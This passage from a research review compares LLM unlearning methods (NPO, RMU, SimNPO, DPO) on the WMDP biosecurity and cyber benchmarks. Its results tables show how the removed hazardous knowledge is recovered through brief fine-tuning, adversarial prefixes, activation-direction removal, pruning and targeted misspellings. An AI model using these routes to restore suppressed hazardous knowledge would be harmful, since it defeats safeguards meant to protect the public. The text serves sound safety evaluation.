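Li and colleagues broke MMLU down by subject to see which scores dropped. The table gives each method's scores, in percent, after unlearning both biosecurity and cybersecurity.

| Model | Method | Virology | College biology | Computer security | College computer science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 52.4 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 40.3 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
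| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 22.9 | 64.6 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Yi-34B | Original | 56.6 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 27.7 | 81.9 | 46.0 | 52.0 |

LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's scores by 12 points on virology and 11 on college biology, about as much as on MMLU as a whole, but by only 6 on the hazardous biology it was meant to remove. On the same model, CUT lowered the college biology score by less than a point but reduced virology, the harmless subject closest to the target, to the level of guessing. One would expect this concentrated damage from a method that works on internal activations.

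A loss like this barely changes the overall MMLU score. Virology accounts for 166 of about 14,000 questions, so a fall of 29.5 points there lowers the total by about a third of a point. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that CUT had barely harmed Zephyr-7B, although the model could no longer answer introductory questions about viruses.

The damage spread further on Yi-34B, where accuracy fell by 38 points on computer security and 15 on college computer science, compared with 13 and 3 on the smaller model. MMLU has only 100 questions on each subject, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 38-point fall is too large for that. In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that RMU also reduces accuracy on introductory virology and computer security.

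Side experiments used CUT to remove physics, law or economics from Zephyr-7B, then tested the model on a related subject it was supposed to keep. The results suggest that the damage depends on how close the two subjects are.

| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Subject to keep | Accuracy on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
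| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |

The mathematics score barely fell, but it had little room to fall, since the original model was less than ten points above chance. The jurisprudence score fell by 39 points, more than the law score did. Knowing law involves knowing a good deal of jurisprudence, and CUT evidently couldn't remove knowledge of law while keeping jurisprudence intact.

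### Safe questions close to the hazardous ones

Virology questions in MMLU are introductory, so they don't show what happens to the expert knowledge that working scientists need. To test this, Diamant and colleagues created boundary questions, which are meant to be as technical as the WMDP questions but safe. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 topics for each field and write four new questions per topic, giving 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. The biology questions focus on topics such as how viruses work, their structure and evolution, and how to diagnose infections. The cybersecurity questions cover the theory of software weaknesses and how to detect attacks.

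GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma-4-31B then checked whether each question was correct, needed professional knowledge and gave no practical help to an attacker. A human expert also checked the cyber questions. Diamant and colleagues did not have a human check the biology questions because it would have taken too much of specialists' time.

For each of the two kinds of question, the last column of the table shows what percentage of its margin over chance each model lost. A perfectly selective method would remove 100% of that margin on the first kind and 0% on the second.

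| Subject | Model | Method | WMDP (%) | Boundary (%) | Lead lost, WMDP / boundary (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9 | 98 | |
| Biology | Zephyr-7B | NPO | 25.3 | 26 | 99 / 99 |
| Biology | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 45.6 | 67 | 50 / 42 |
| Biology | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7 | 47 | 84 / 70 |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1 | 100 | |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B | NPO | 29.5 | 36 | 90 / 85 |
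| Biology | Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 26.1 | 29 | 98 / 95 |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0 | 26 | 100 / 99 |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | Original | 41.8 | 96 | |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | NPO | 32.5 | 56 | 55 / 56 |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 34.0 | 62 | 46 / 48 |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.4 | 46 | 68 / 70 |
| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | Original | 44.4 | 97 | |
| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | NPO | 36.2 | 77 | 42 / 28 |
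| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 27.6 | 35 | 87 / 86 |
| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 26.6 | 25 | 92 / 100 |

Each method removed about the same share of the closely related safe knowledge as of the hazardous knowledge. The two shares differ by no more than 15 percentage points in any row. With only 100 questions, the sampling error on a boundary score can reach ten points, which is enough to explain much of even the largest gaps.

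Comparing boundary scores across methods requires accounting for how much each model forgot. On Zephyr-7B in biology, SimNPO scored 67%, RMU 47% and NPO 26%, and the models that scored higher had forgotten less. SimNPO kept more safe biology because it also kept more of the dangerous biology.

On high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by only 3 points, from 72% to 69%, while NPO lowered it to 37%. RMU's losses began with topics closer to the knowledge being removed. On Llama-3-8B, however, where Diamant and colleagues trained RMU themselves, RMU scored 38% on the biology questions, below NPO's 54%.

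The boundary questions are also flawed. The original models score 96% to 100% on them, but only 42% to 44% on the cyber questions, which are supposed to be equally difficult. A seven-billion-parameter model doesn't have near-perfect expert knowledge of computer security, so either the boundary questions are much easier than intended or their wrong options give the answer away, as they sometimes do in WMDP. If the wrong options give the answer away, part of the drop would come from a model losing its ability to spot the odd option out rather than its knowledge of biology. A human expert confirmed that the cyber questions were correct, but that doesn't rule out such clues.

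Diamant and colleagues also put other boundary questions, with their answers, before each biology question, which should help the models. The original models still scored 99% or 100%, but the NPO, SimNPO and RMU versions of both models all scored exactly 25%, down from 67% for SimNPO on Zephyr-7B. Six models are unlikely to all score exactly 25 out of 100 by guessing, so each probably gave one letter every time. A biologist in the middle of a long, legitimate conversation about viruses might therefore get much worse answers than the single-question scores suggest.

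### Which damage RMU shares

RMU also loses safe knowledge close to the target and produces some broken text. Its written answers to hazardous questions are often nonsense, and its answers on harmless subjects can be too. When Liao and colleagues asked their RMU model which way a foot moves when it is abducted, it replied with a string of symbols. TAR's entailment score of 0.00 shows that changing internal activations can leave a model as unable to answer as SimNPO does. Fan and colleagues found that TAR also did markedly worse than RMU on written tests of general ability.

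Lowering likelihoods is the main cause of the model's failure to write about anything else, such as a sum or an ordinary history question. One plausible reason is that gradient ascent and NPO don't give the model replacement text to learn. DPO trains the model to write a refusal, and on Llama-3-8B its IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed comparable to the original model's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal, because Fan and colleagues trained DPO on question-answer pairs and NPO on whole papers. Łucki and colleagues trained NPO on question-answer pairs, and their model kept more of its MMLU score. It might also write better, but their results for it come from multiple-choice questions.

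NPO doesn't always destroy a model's ability to write. When Liao and colleagues used it to remove 5% of the invented authors in TOFU, the model still solved 44.1% of GSM8K problems, close to the 47.1% solved after RMU. It solved 0.2% after gradient ascent and 3.9% after GradDiff. NPO's shrinking updates seem to have protected the model's arithmetic when the forget set was small and narrow. Gradient ascent and GradDiff, whose updates don't shrink in this way, destroyed nearly all of it even on this forget set.

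## Recovery through further fine-tuning

After a developer uses unlearning on a model to remove hazardous knowledge, anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it further. Customers can also do this if the company that runs the model offers fine-tuning through its interface. In experiments on gradient difference, NPO and RMU, further fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy on hazardous questions, sometimes within a few dozen steps.

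The recovered accuracy is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have either taught the model the facts again or exposed facts that were still in its weights. If the model relearned them, unlearning had worked, and the attacker needed dangerous texts to undo it. Otherwise, unlearning had only hidden the facts, and an attacker might not need such texts.

### Retrieved or taught again

To test RMU, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the whole cyber forget set, which restored its score on the cyber questions. But that set is full of detailed material on offensive security, so a model that had never seen any of it might have improved too. The result therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge was still in the model or was learned during fine-tuning.

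Ideally, researchers would give the same fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to a model that never learned the subject, then compare the two. Few such models exist, so researchers limit what a model could learn from the fine-tuning data. Łucki and colleagues chose texts that have low mutual information with the hazardous knowledge, which means the texts contain almost no information about the answers. If accuracy returns after this fine-tuning, the model probably had the answers already.

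The fine-tuning examples came from three sources: the forget set, the benchmark's retain set of general biology papers, and Wikitext, which overlaps least with the hazardous subject. Between 5 and 1,000 examples came from each source.

Fine-tuning on few examples also limits reteaching, because a short text can hold only a limited number of facts. But *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) objects that the speed of recovery has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many examples a model would need if the knowledge were really gone. A method designed to slow down fine-tuning could also do well on a speed test without removing any knowledge.

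### Ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B with low-rank adaptation for three epochs, updating on one example at a time, so ten examples meant 30 updates. They used DPO as their example of refusal training. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Subject | Fine-tuning data | NPO | DPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
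| Biology (original model: 64.4) | None | 29.5 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| Biology | 5 forget-set examples | 47.4 (51%) | 57.3 (81%) | 62.4 (94%) |
| Biology | 10 retain-set examples | 52.7 (66%) | 57.0 (80%) | 61.6 (92%) |
| Cyber (original model: 42.6) | None | 32.7 | 33.5 | 27.7 |
| Cyber | 5 forget-set examples | 40.0 (74%) | 40.0 (71%) | 41.7 (94%) |

With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three biology models recovered completely. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples cost less than two points of MMLU.

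The RMU result is hard to explain as reteaching. Fine-tuning on ten examples of harmless biology raised the score by 31.7 points, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions. Ten texts chosen to avoid dangerous topics can't contain the answers to 400 expert questions on those topics.

The small fine-tuning runs are less conclusive for NPO. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text but the NPO and DPO models on multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, so the NPO model could also have learned test-taking habits. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and the NPO model scored 47.4% after five examples. If the longest option also tends to be correct in the generated questions, a model with no knowledge of the subject could have come close to this score. The full recovery after 1,000 harmless questions is better evidence, because a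 score around 64% is far higher than choosing the longest option can explain.

The ten retain-set questions came from the same generated set that Łucki and colleagues had used for NPO's retain loss, so the model had trained on questions like these throughout unlearning, while the forget loss counteracted their effect. Without the forget loss, 30 updates on more such questions restored two-thirds of the accuracy that NPO had removed by training on about 10,000 hazardous questions three times over.

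NPO recovered more slowly than RMU and DPO in biology, which Łucki and colleagues interpreted as a sign of "deep unlearning". Differences in the training data complicate this interpretation, because the RMU model was trained on paper abstracts, which are much longer than questions, and so saw more text per example. In cybersecurity, NPO and DPO both finished at 40.0%. Their recovered shares are rough estimates, because NPO had removed only 9.9 points and a one-point error in its final score changes its share by about 10 percentage points.

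These results matter for companies that sell fine-tuning, because screening customers' data for dangerous content would not flag ten questions about ordinary biology. A customer building a tool for biology students might restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

### Twenty, forty and sixty passages

In their paper on relearning attacks, Fan and colleagues avoided the difference in format by fine-tuning every model on passages from the biology forget set. They started from versions of Zephyr-7B treated with NPO, GradDiff and RMU, and averaged each result over five random draws of passages. The table gives UE (one minus accuracy). The original model's UE is about 0.35, based on the 65% accuracy the same group reports in *Simplicity Prevails*.

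| Fine-tuning data | NPO | GradDiff | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 20 passages, 1 epoch | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 40 passages, 1 epoch | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 60 passages, 1 epoch | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 passages, 2 epochs | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20 passages, 3 epochs | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Fine-tuning on 20 passages restored 44% of what NPO had removed, compared with 74% for GradDiff and 87% for RMU. Fine-tuning on 60 passages restored at least 95% for all three methods. NPO therefore resists recovery longer than RMU when both models see the same text, but only by about 20 passages.

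General damage to the model doesn't by itself explain NPO's resistance. The NPO and GradDiff models had nearly the same MMLU accuracy (44% and 43%) and had forgotten about the same amount, yet fine-tuning on the first 20 passages reversed far more of GradDiff's unlearning. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU is easy to reverse because it changes only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them. This may be part of the reason, but GradDiff usually changes the whole model and did little better than RMU once the attacker had 40 passages.

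The last two rows of the table also help to show whether fine-tuning retrieves the facts or teaches them again. If the passages were teaching the facts again, 60 different passages should work better than the same 20 repeated three times, because they contain about three times as much information. The results are the same to two decimal places for all three methods, so the variety of the text apparently didn't affect recovery, although the amount of training did.

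A more recent experiment weakens that argument. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used plain NPO on the same model as a baseline for its own defence. As in Fan and colleagues' results, the NPO model's UE started at 0.74 and fell to 0.37 after training on 60 passages. After three epochs, however, it fell only to 0.49, compared with 0.37 in Fan and colleagues' results. This corresponds to an accuracy of 51% rather than 63%, and a recovered share of about 64% rather than 95%.

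The difference may come from the attack settings, such as the learning rate or the number of passages in each epoch. But if both groups repeated 20 passages, new text helped more than repeated text in Nguyen and colleagues' runs, and some of the recovery from 60 passages could be reteaching. Either way, a UE of 0.49 after relearning depends on the attack as well as on NPO. Someone comparing NPO with a new defence needs to run the same attack on both, and the attack must be strong enough for the undefended model to recover fully.

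Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned their NPO model on 60 samples unrelated to biology, using either news articles, school arithmetic problems or sentences from film reviews. In all three cases, plain NPO ended with a lower UE than a version hardened against relearning.

In the printed examples, the relearned NPO models also wrote answers like the original model's again. This matters because an attacker needs usable text, which NPO often leaves a model unable to produce. Fine-tuning on a few dozen passages seems to restore the model's writing as well as its test score, at least on the questions shown.

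### Related texts and unrelated tasks

The twelve-method comparison on Llama-3-8B used much heavier fine-tuning. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested each method in two ways:

| Test | Data | Steps | Batch size | Examples seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-domain relearning | Biology forget set | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Out-of-domain fine-tuning | Arithmetic, film reviews or sentence pairs | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |

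The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ in both. Before either test, the NPO model scored 28% on WMDP-Bio and the RMU model 27%.

Fine-tuning on the forget set and on unrelated tasks both raised accuracy on the hazardous questions. The forget set raised it more, even with a twentieth as many examples. Among methods without added hardening, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally kept more of their unlearning than RMU after training on the forget set. After training on unrelated tasks, however, NPO could lose more of its unlearning than RMU, as measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

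Relearning on 400 in-domain passages can't show whether the model retrieved the facts or learned them again. Unlearning used about 500 passages (125 steps at the same batch size), so the attacker trained on nearly as much text as the defender. The forget set also contains the papers that the benchmark's writers used to generate the questions. Still, 400 passages can come from at most 2% of the papers in the set, which limits how many answers the passages could have supplied directly.

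NPO's advantage on Llama-3-8B is more surprising because the attack was heavier, and on Zephyr-7B the advantage had almost disappeared after 60 passages. One possible reason is that the NPO run on Llama-3-8B changed the weights more. Fan and colleagues searched unlearning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the search on Zephyr-7B went no higher than 10⁻⁵. A model that has moved further from its original weights may take longer to relearn the removed knowledge, and may also have lost more general ability. The comparison doesn't show how well NPO would resist fine-tuning at a setting that left the MMLU score intact.

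What each method changes may explain the reversal on unrelated tasks. RMU disrupts the model mainly on hazardous text, which arithmetic problems don't contain. Its retain loss keeps the model's activations on ordinary text close to the original ones, so training on arithmetic has little damage to repair. NPO damages the model's output on all kinds of text. Training the model to write out solutions or choose a label directly counteracts that damage, and may restore hazardous answers along with ordinary ones.

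This also reconciles the result with Łucki and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples nearly undid RMU. Those examples were harmless but about biology. RMU often damages knowledge of ordinary virology as well as dangerous virology, so training on general biology can affect the part of the model that RMU disrupted. Whether fine-tuning data is unrelated to the removed knowledge therefore depends on the unlearning method as much as on the data's subject.

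### Facts the fine-tuning data leaves out

Deeb and Roger designed a test that permits a lot of fine-tuning without the risk of reteaching. They begin with a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed that fact, the finished weights shouldn't depend on which year was correct. Let Y be the right answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Removal then means

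I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero only when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out the year 1200 without having learned the date.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, apply unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and then tests it on V. Since the facts in T don't help the model answer questions about those in V, any accuracy it recovers on V must come from information still in the weights.

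They built four datasets for this:

- **Years** asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- **MMLU** groups the benchmark's subjects into ten categories with little in common. The model unlearns five, and the attacker trains on four of these and takes the test on the fifth.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is a filtered version of WMDP. The full benchmark wouldn't work, because some questions rely on the same piece of information and others test a skill.
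- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

Each dataset had five splits of 157 questions. The attacker fine-tuned the model on four splits (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. Unlearning used plain text, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on text that states wrong answers as fact. To keep the comparison realistic, the main results include only models whose accuracy on the retain questions fell by no more than 5%.

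Gradient difference and RMU both lowered accuracy before the attack. Fine-tuning on T then brought accuracy on V close to its original level for all three datasets of pretraining knowledge. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, and Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods hid most of the information.

The 88% rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. It overstates the recovered share because it doesn't subtract the accuracy that survived unlearning. Suppose the original model scores 65% and unlearning lowers this to 25%. The rate is then 25 / 65, or 38%, before any attack. A rate of 88% means a score of 57.2%, so the recovered share is (57.2 − 25) / (65 − 25), or about 80%. This is still a large recovery, but unlearning may have removed more knowledge than the 88% rate suggests.

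However, dividing by the fine-tuned original model's score is useful because that model is also trained on 628 multiple-choice questions, so any benefit from learning the format or picking the longest option should raise both scores. This makes the result more convincing than NPO's recovery from five questions in Łucki and colleagues' experiment.

The 2024 experiment didn't include NPO, and its 5% limit ruled out the more destructive settings that likelihood-lowering methods often need to bring WMDP scores down to chance. Each result also averages only two choices of V, or 314 questions, so the sampling error is about five points either way.

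Deeb and Roger's results for the invented birthdays suggest that unlearning is harder to reverse when the model learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning. TOFU and MUSE both introduce their target texts this way, so a method that resists relearning on those benchmarks may resist it less well for biosecurity knowledge, which a model learns in pretraining.

### What a little training repairs

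One explanation for why training on one set of facts brings back another is that both depend on the same general features. To answer a question about a virus, a model needs the particular fact and also features that it uses for thousands of questions. These features recognise that the text is about biology, represent its terms, connect the question to stored knowledge, and turn the result into an answer. Disrupting any of them makes the model fail on the whole subject, even if every fact is still in the weights.

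Minimizing an unlearning loss favors this kind of disruption. Erasing facts one at a time would require changing whatever stores each fact, and each change would raise the model's loss on only a few passages. Changing a shared feature raises the loss on nearly all the passages at once, so gradient descent should make that change first. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions that fine-tuning restores fastest.

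If this is right, fine-tuning can repair the damaged features with data that uses them, even if that data doesn't contain the lost facts. This would explain why ten harmless biology texts can restore hundreds of answers, why repeating 20 passages can work as well as training on 60, and why training on T helps with V. The MMLU version of Deeb and Roger's test is particularly informative because the attacker trained on different subjects from the one tested, so whatever that training repaired can't have been specific to one field.

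Fan and colleagues moved the weights of their NPO model along two random directions and plotted the prediction loss on the forget set. The loss was high at the unlearned weights but changed sharply close to them. Small changes to the weights may therefore undo part of NPO's effect, even if they aren't chosen for that purpose. This evidence is weak, though, because the plot covers only two directions in a space of seven billion dimensions, and a lower prediction loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

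An attacker who does have forget-set text can also benefit when unlearning has made that text extremely improbable. Ordinary training has its largest gradients on improbable tokens, so after gradient ascent or NPO, relearning the forget set begins with gradients close to their maximum. Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for plain gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss, where their guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow weakens as the gradients get larger.

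This explanation fits NPO's slow initial recovery less well. NPO and GradDiff should both disrupt shared features, and they did about equal damage to MMLU on Zephyr-7B, yet fine-tuning on 20 passages restored much less after NPO than after GradDiff. NPO may have changed more features, or changed them in a way that takes longer to reverse. It may also have removed a small part of the knowledge itself, which the model could then have relearned from 40 or 60 forget-set passages. Running Deeb and Roger's test on an NPO model would help distinguish these possibilities, because the attacker could train for as long as necessary without supplying any of the answers.

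## Recovery through adversarial prompts and changes inside the model

Fine-tuning leaves some doubt about whether a model relearned the answers or had them all along. Other tests reduce that doubt because they don't train the model. They change the prompt, alter the activations while the model runs, or delete or round off some of the weights. If accuracy on the hazardous questions still rises, unlearning probably left some of the knowledge in place.

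The tests differ in the access they need and in what a positive result shows.

| Test | Access needed | What a rise in accuracy shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording, example questions, staged conversations | Prompts only | Ordinary users can reach the knowledge |
| Adversarial prefix | Weights to find it, prompts only to use it | The knowledge is still there, unless the prefix supplied it |
| Layer readout | Reading activations | A middle layer holds answers that later layers suppress |
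| Direction removal | Changing activations | Unlearning added a disturbance that someone can cancel |
| Pruning | Changing weights | A small share of the weights suppresses the knowledge |
| Quantization | Changing weights | Unlearning relied on changes small enough to round away |

Łucki and colleagues' prefix search also needs the original model, so it is mainly useful for diagnosis. It would become a practical threat if a prefix found on a public model also worked on a similar model that users can reach only through an interface.

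### Four tests on one set of models

Łucki and colleagues ran four of these tests on their biology versions of Zephyr-7B and again included DPO for comparison. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio in percent, with the recovered share in brackets. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | NPO | DPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.5 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| Layer readout | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) | 31.8 (6%) |
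| Adversarial prefix | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) | 53.9 (70%) |
| Direction removal | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) | 64.7 (101%) |
| Pruning | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) | 54.0 (70%) |

Direction removal estimates the direction in which unlearning shifted the activations on hazardous text, then cancels that shift while the model runs. It undid RMU completely and left MMLU accuracy at 57.3%. RMU is easy to undo this way because it trains three layers to push activations towards one fixed vector. Cancelling the shift in those three layers was enough for full recovery, and cancelling it in just one of them brought accuracy to 56.7%.

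For NPO, by contrast, intervening on one layer at a time never raised accuracy above about 38%. Intervening on every layer recovered part of the lost accuracy, raising it to 45.1%, but also damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%.

NPO's 45% may understate how much knowledge this test can recover, because an early version of the test understated it for RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* introduced direction removal for RMU, using one direction for the whole network. This restored most of the model's coherence but only part of its knowledge, reaching 54.2%. The post concluded that RMU also has a deeper effect, which keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the disturbance is gone. When Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each layer, they recovered the remaining knowledge too, so the apparent deeper effect was a limit of the test. Using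 harmless text in place of the original model to estimate the directions has likewise raised NPO's figure to 49.4%, a recovered share of 57%.

Layer readout turns the activations after each layer into a prediction of the next token and reports the accuracy of the best layer. For RMU, no layer did much better than chance, even though direction removal recovered all of the knowledge from the same model. The readout failed because RMU distorts the activations early in the network, and they stay distorted in later layers. A failed readout is therefore very weak evidence of removal. NPO's 38.6% is more informative because some layer ranks the right answer higher than the final output does, although picking the best of 32 layers inflates the score a little.

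Łucki and colleagues pruned the models by deleting weights that matter for hazardous text but contribute little to general questions. They deleted 2.0% of the NPO model's weights and 0.9% of the RMU model's. The NPO model's accuracy rose by 10.9 points. Deleting weights can't teach a model virology, and accuracy would have fallen if those weights had stored the knowledge, so the rise suggests that the weights were suppressing it.

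In every test except layer readout, NPO kept more of its unlearning than RMU did, and it kept more than DPO in all four.

### The same attack, the opposite ranking

Two years later, Diamant and colleagues used the same family of prefix attacks and found RMU far more robust than NPO. They also tried two conversational attacks and reported whichever of the three recovered the most knowledge. For biology on Zephyr-7B, the prefix attack recovered the most for both NPO and RMU.

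| Study | Model | WMDP-Bio, before → after prefix (%) | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Łucki and colleagues | Their own NPO model | 29.5 → 46.0 | 47% |
| Diamant and colleagues | Public NPO checkpoint | 25.3 → 51.7 | 65% |
| Łucki and colleagues | Released RMU checkpoint | 29.9 → 53.9 | 70% |
| Diamant and colleagues | Released RMU checkpoint | 31.7 → 36.4 | 14% |

The two studies attacked different NPO models but the same RMU checkpoint. Most of the reversal comes from RMU, whose score after the attack is 17.5 points lower in the later study, while NPO's is 5.7 points higher. Because the RMU checkpoint is the same, the difference in its scores must come from the attack or from how each group ran the test.

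The accuracy that a prefix search recovers is a lower bound on the recoverable accuracy, so a search that recovers less doesn't invalidate one that recovered more. For the released RMU checkpoint, the bound is 53.9%.

The later search may have fallen short for several reasons. Łucki and colleagues adapted their search to RMU, which earlier prefix attacks had failed to break. They had noticed that once a hazardous word appears in the RMU model's input, the activations for every later word are also distorted, so a prefix has to work before that point. Diamant and colleagues started from the published code but weighted the parts of the search objective differently. The result also depends partly on luck, because it varies with where the search begins. Łucki and colleagues made at least 24 prefixes for RMU, with widely varying scores, and presumably reported the best.

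Prompt format could account for the whole gap. Some of the prefixes worked only with Zephyr's chat template or only without it. One gave 51.4% in one format and 31.2% in the other. A mismatch between the search and test formats would therefore be enough to reduce a strong result to something like 36.4%.

The SimNPO result suggests that the later searches sometimes failed. The public SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 45.6% on biology with no attack but 41.4% with the prefix found for it, so an empty prefix would have worked better.

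The difference between the NPO models is harder to explain. The model from Łucki and colleagues was trained on questions in the benchmark's layout, which may have made the correct letter particularly hard to recover. The public checkpoint lost far more general ability. If its low score came partly from suppressing all four letters at once, a prefix that made the model usable again could restore many answers together.

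These results don't support ranking RMU above NPO for resistance to prefixes on Zephyr-7B. The better-adapted attack recovered more from RMU, and NPO's recovered share was between 47% and 65%, depending on the model.

### Llama-3 and the cybersecurity questions

Two rankings on Llama-3-8B conflict in the same way. In the twelve-method comparison, Fan and colleagues found that GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally resisted prefixes better than RMU and its relatives, but Diamant and colleagues found the reverse. The table shows Diamant and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B and the cyber questions, using the strongest of their three attacks in each case.

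| Subject | Model | Method | Before → after attack (%) | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B | NPO | 29.5 → 54.2 | 62% |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 26.1 → 60.1 | 79% |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0 → 28.1 | 7% |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | NPO | 32.5 → 36.8 | 47% |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 34.0 → 33.5 | None |
| Cyber | Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.4 → 31.8 | 12% |
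| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | NPO | 36.2 → 41.7 | 67% |
| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 27.6 → 38.7 | 66% |
| Cyber | Llama-3-8B | RMU | 26.6 → 26.6 | 0% |

Each group trained its own RMU version of Llama-3-8B. The one in the twelve-method comparison still scored 60% on MMLU, but Diamant and colleagues' biology model scored only 40.2%, and their cyber model had collapsed. A collapsed model can't answer questions after an attack either, so the 0% in the last row isn't evidence of robust unlearning.

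Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that NPO did well in their ranking because it and related methods damage the model's ability to generate text, which makes it less responsive to adversarial prompts. That may be part of the explanation, but general damage doesn't reliably protect a model. After SimNPO, Llama-3-8B scored 37.1% on MMLU, lower than the RMU biology model, and a prefix still recovered 79% of what SimNPO had removed.

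With that prefix, the SimNPO model scored much higher on expert biology (60.1%) than it did on MMLU's general questions without the prefix. Much of the general knowledge it appeared to lose must therefore be hidden too. Running MMLU with the prefix would measure how much.

In the twelve-method comparison, resistance to prefixes also correlated more strongly with resistance to relearning on the forget set than with resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Prefix attacks and relearning both use material from the hazardous subject, so they may reverse the same changes that unlearning made to the model.

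Łucki and colleagues found a smaller difference between the methods on the cyber questions. A prefix raised NPO's accuracy from 32.7% to 37.0% and RMU's from 27.7% to 35.3%, recovering 43% and 51% of the accuracy each method had removed. These shares are too close to rank the methods, given how little NPO had removed. Pruning separated them much more clearly, recovering 95% of what RMU had removed but only 4% of what NPO had.

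Direction removal at every layer reduced the NPO cyber model to around chance on both WMDP-Cyber and MMLU. Applied to only one middle layer, it brought the WMDP-Cyber score to 35.0% and kept MMLU at 55.4%. The RMU model reached 41.6% on WMDP-Cyber with no loss on MMLU, again a nearly complete recovery.

### Prompts that anyone can write

Most users can reword a question, put examples before it, or lead up to it in conversation, even though they can't search for a prefix or change the model's activations.

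In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and LLMU, the older method based on gradient ascent. They report that adding five example questions to the prompt or simply rewording it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so those models must have started below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the gain may therefore have come from getting the model to produce a valid answer at all.

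*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports much weaker results for an RMU version of Llama-3-8B. Six ways of rewriting the biology questions produced scores from 25.1% to 28.8%, compared with 27.3% for the originals, and five example questions didn't help either. Łucki and colleagues likewise recovered little knowledge after RMU with paraphrases, translations or examples.

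They had more success by altering the spelling of words that triggered RMU's distortion. Alterations placed at random had almost no effect. When they used the model's activations to choose where to make the changes, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the altered questions. NPO and DPO models also scored higher on these questions, even though the alterations were designed for RMU. The altered questions are ordinary text, but writing them required access to the model's internals.

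The two conversational attacks that Diamant and colleagues tried recovered almost nothing from models trained with NPO. On Zephyr-7B, the biology score after NPO went from 25.3% to 27.2% with one attack and 24.7% with the other. Across NPO, SimNPO and RMU, the largest gain on either subject was 3.3 points, for NPO on the cyber questions. This isn't very surprising, because such conversations are designed to talk a model out of refusing, and these models mostly answer wrongly or produce nonsense instead, which persuasion doesn't fix.

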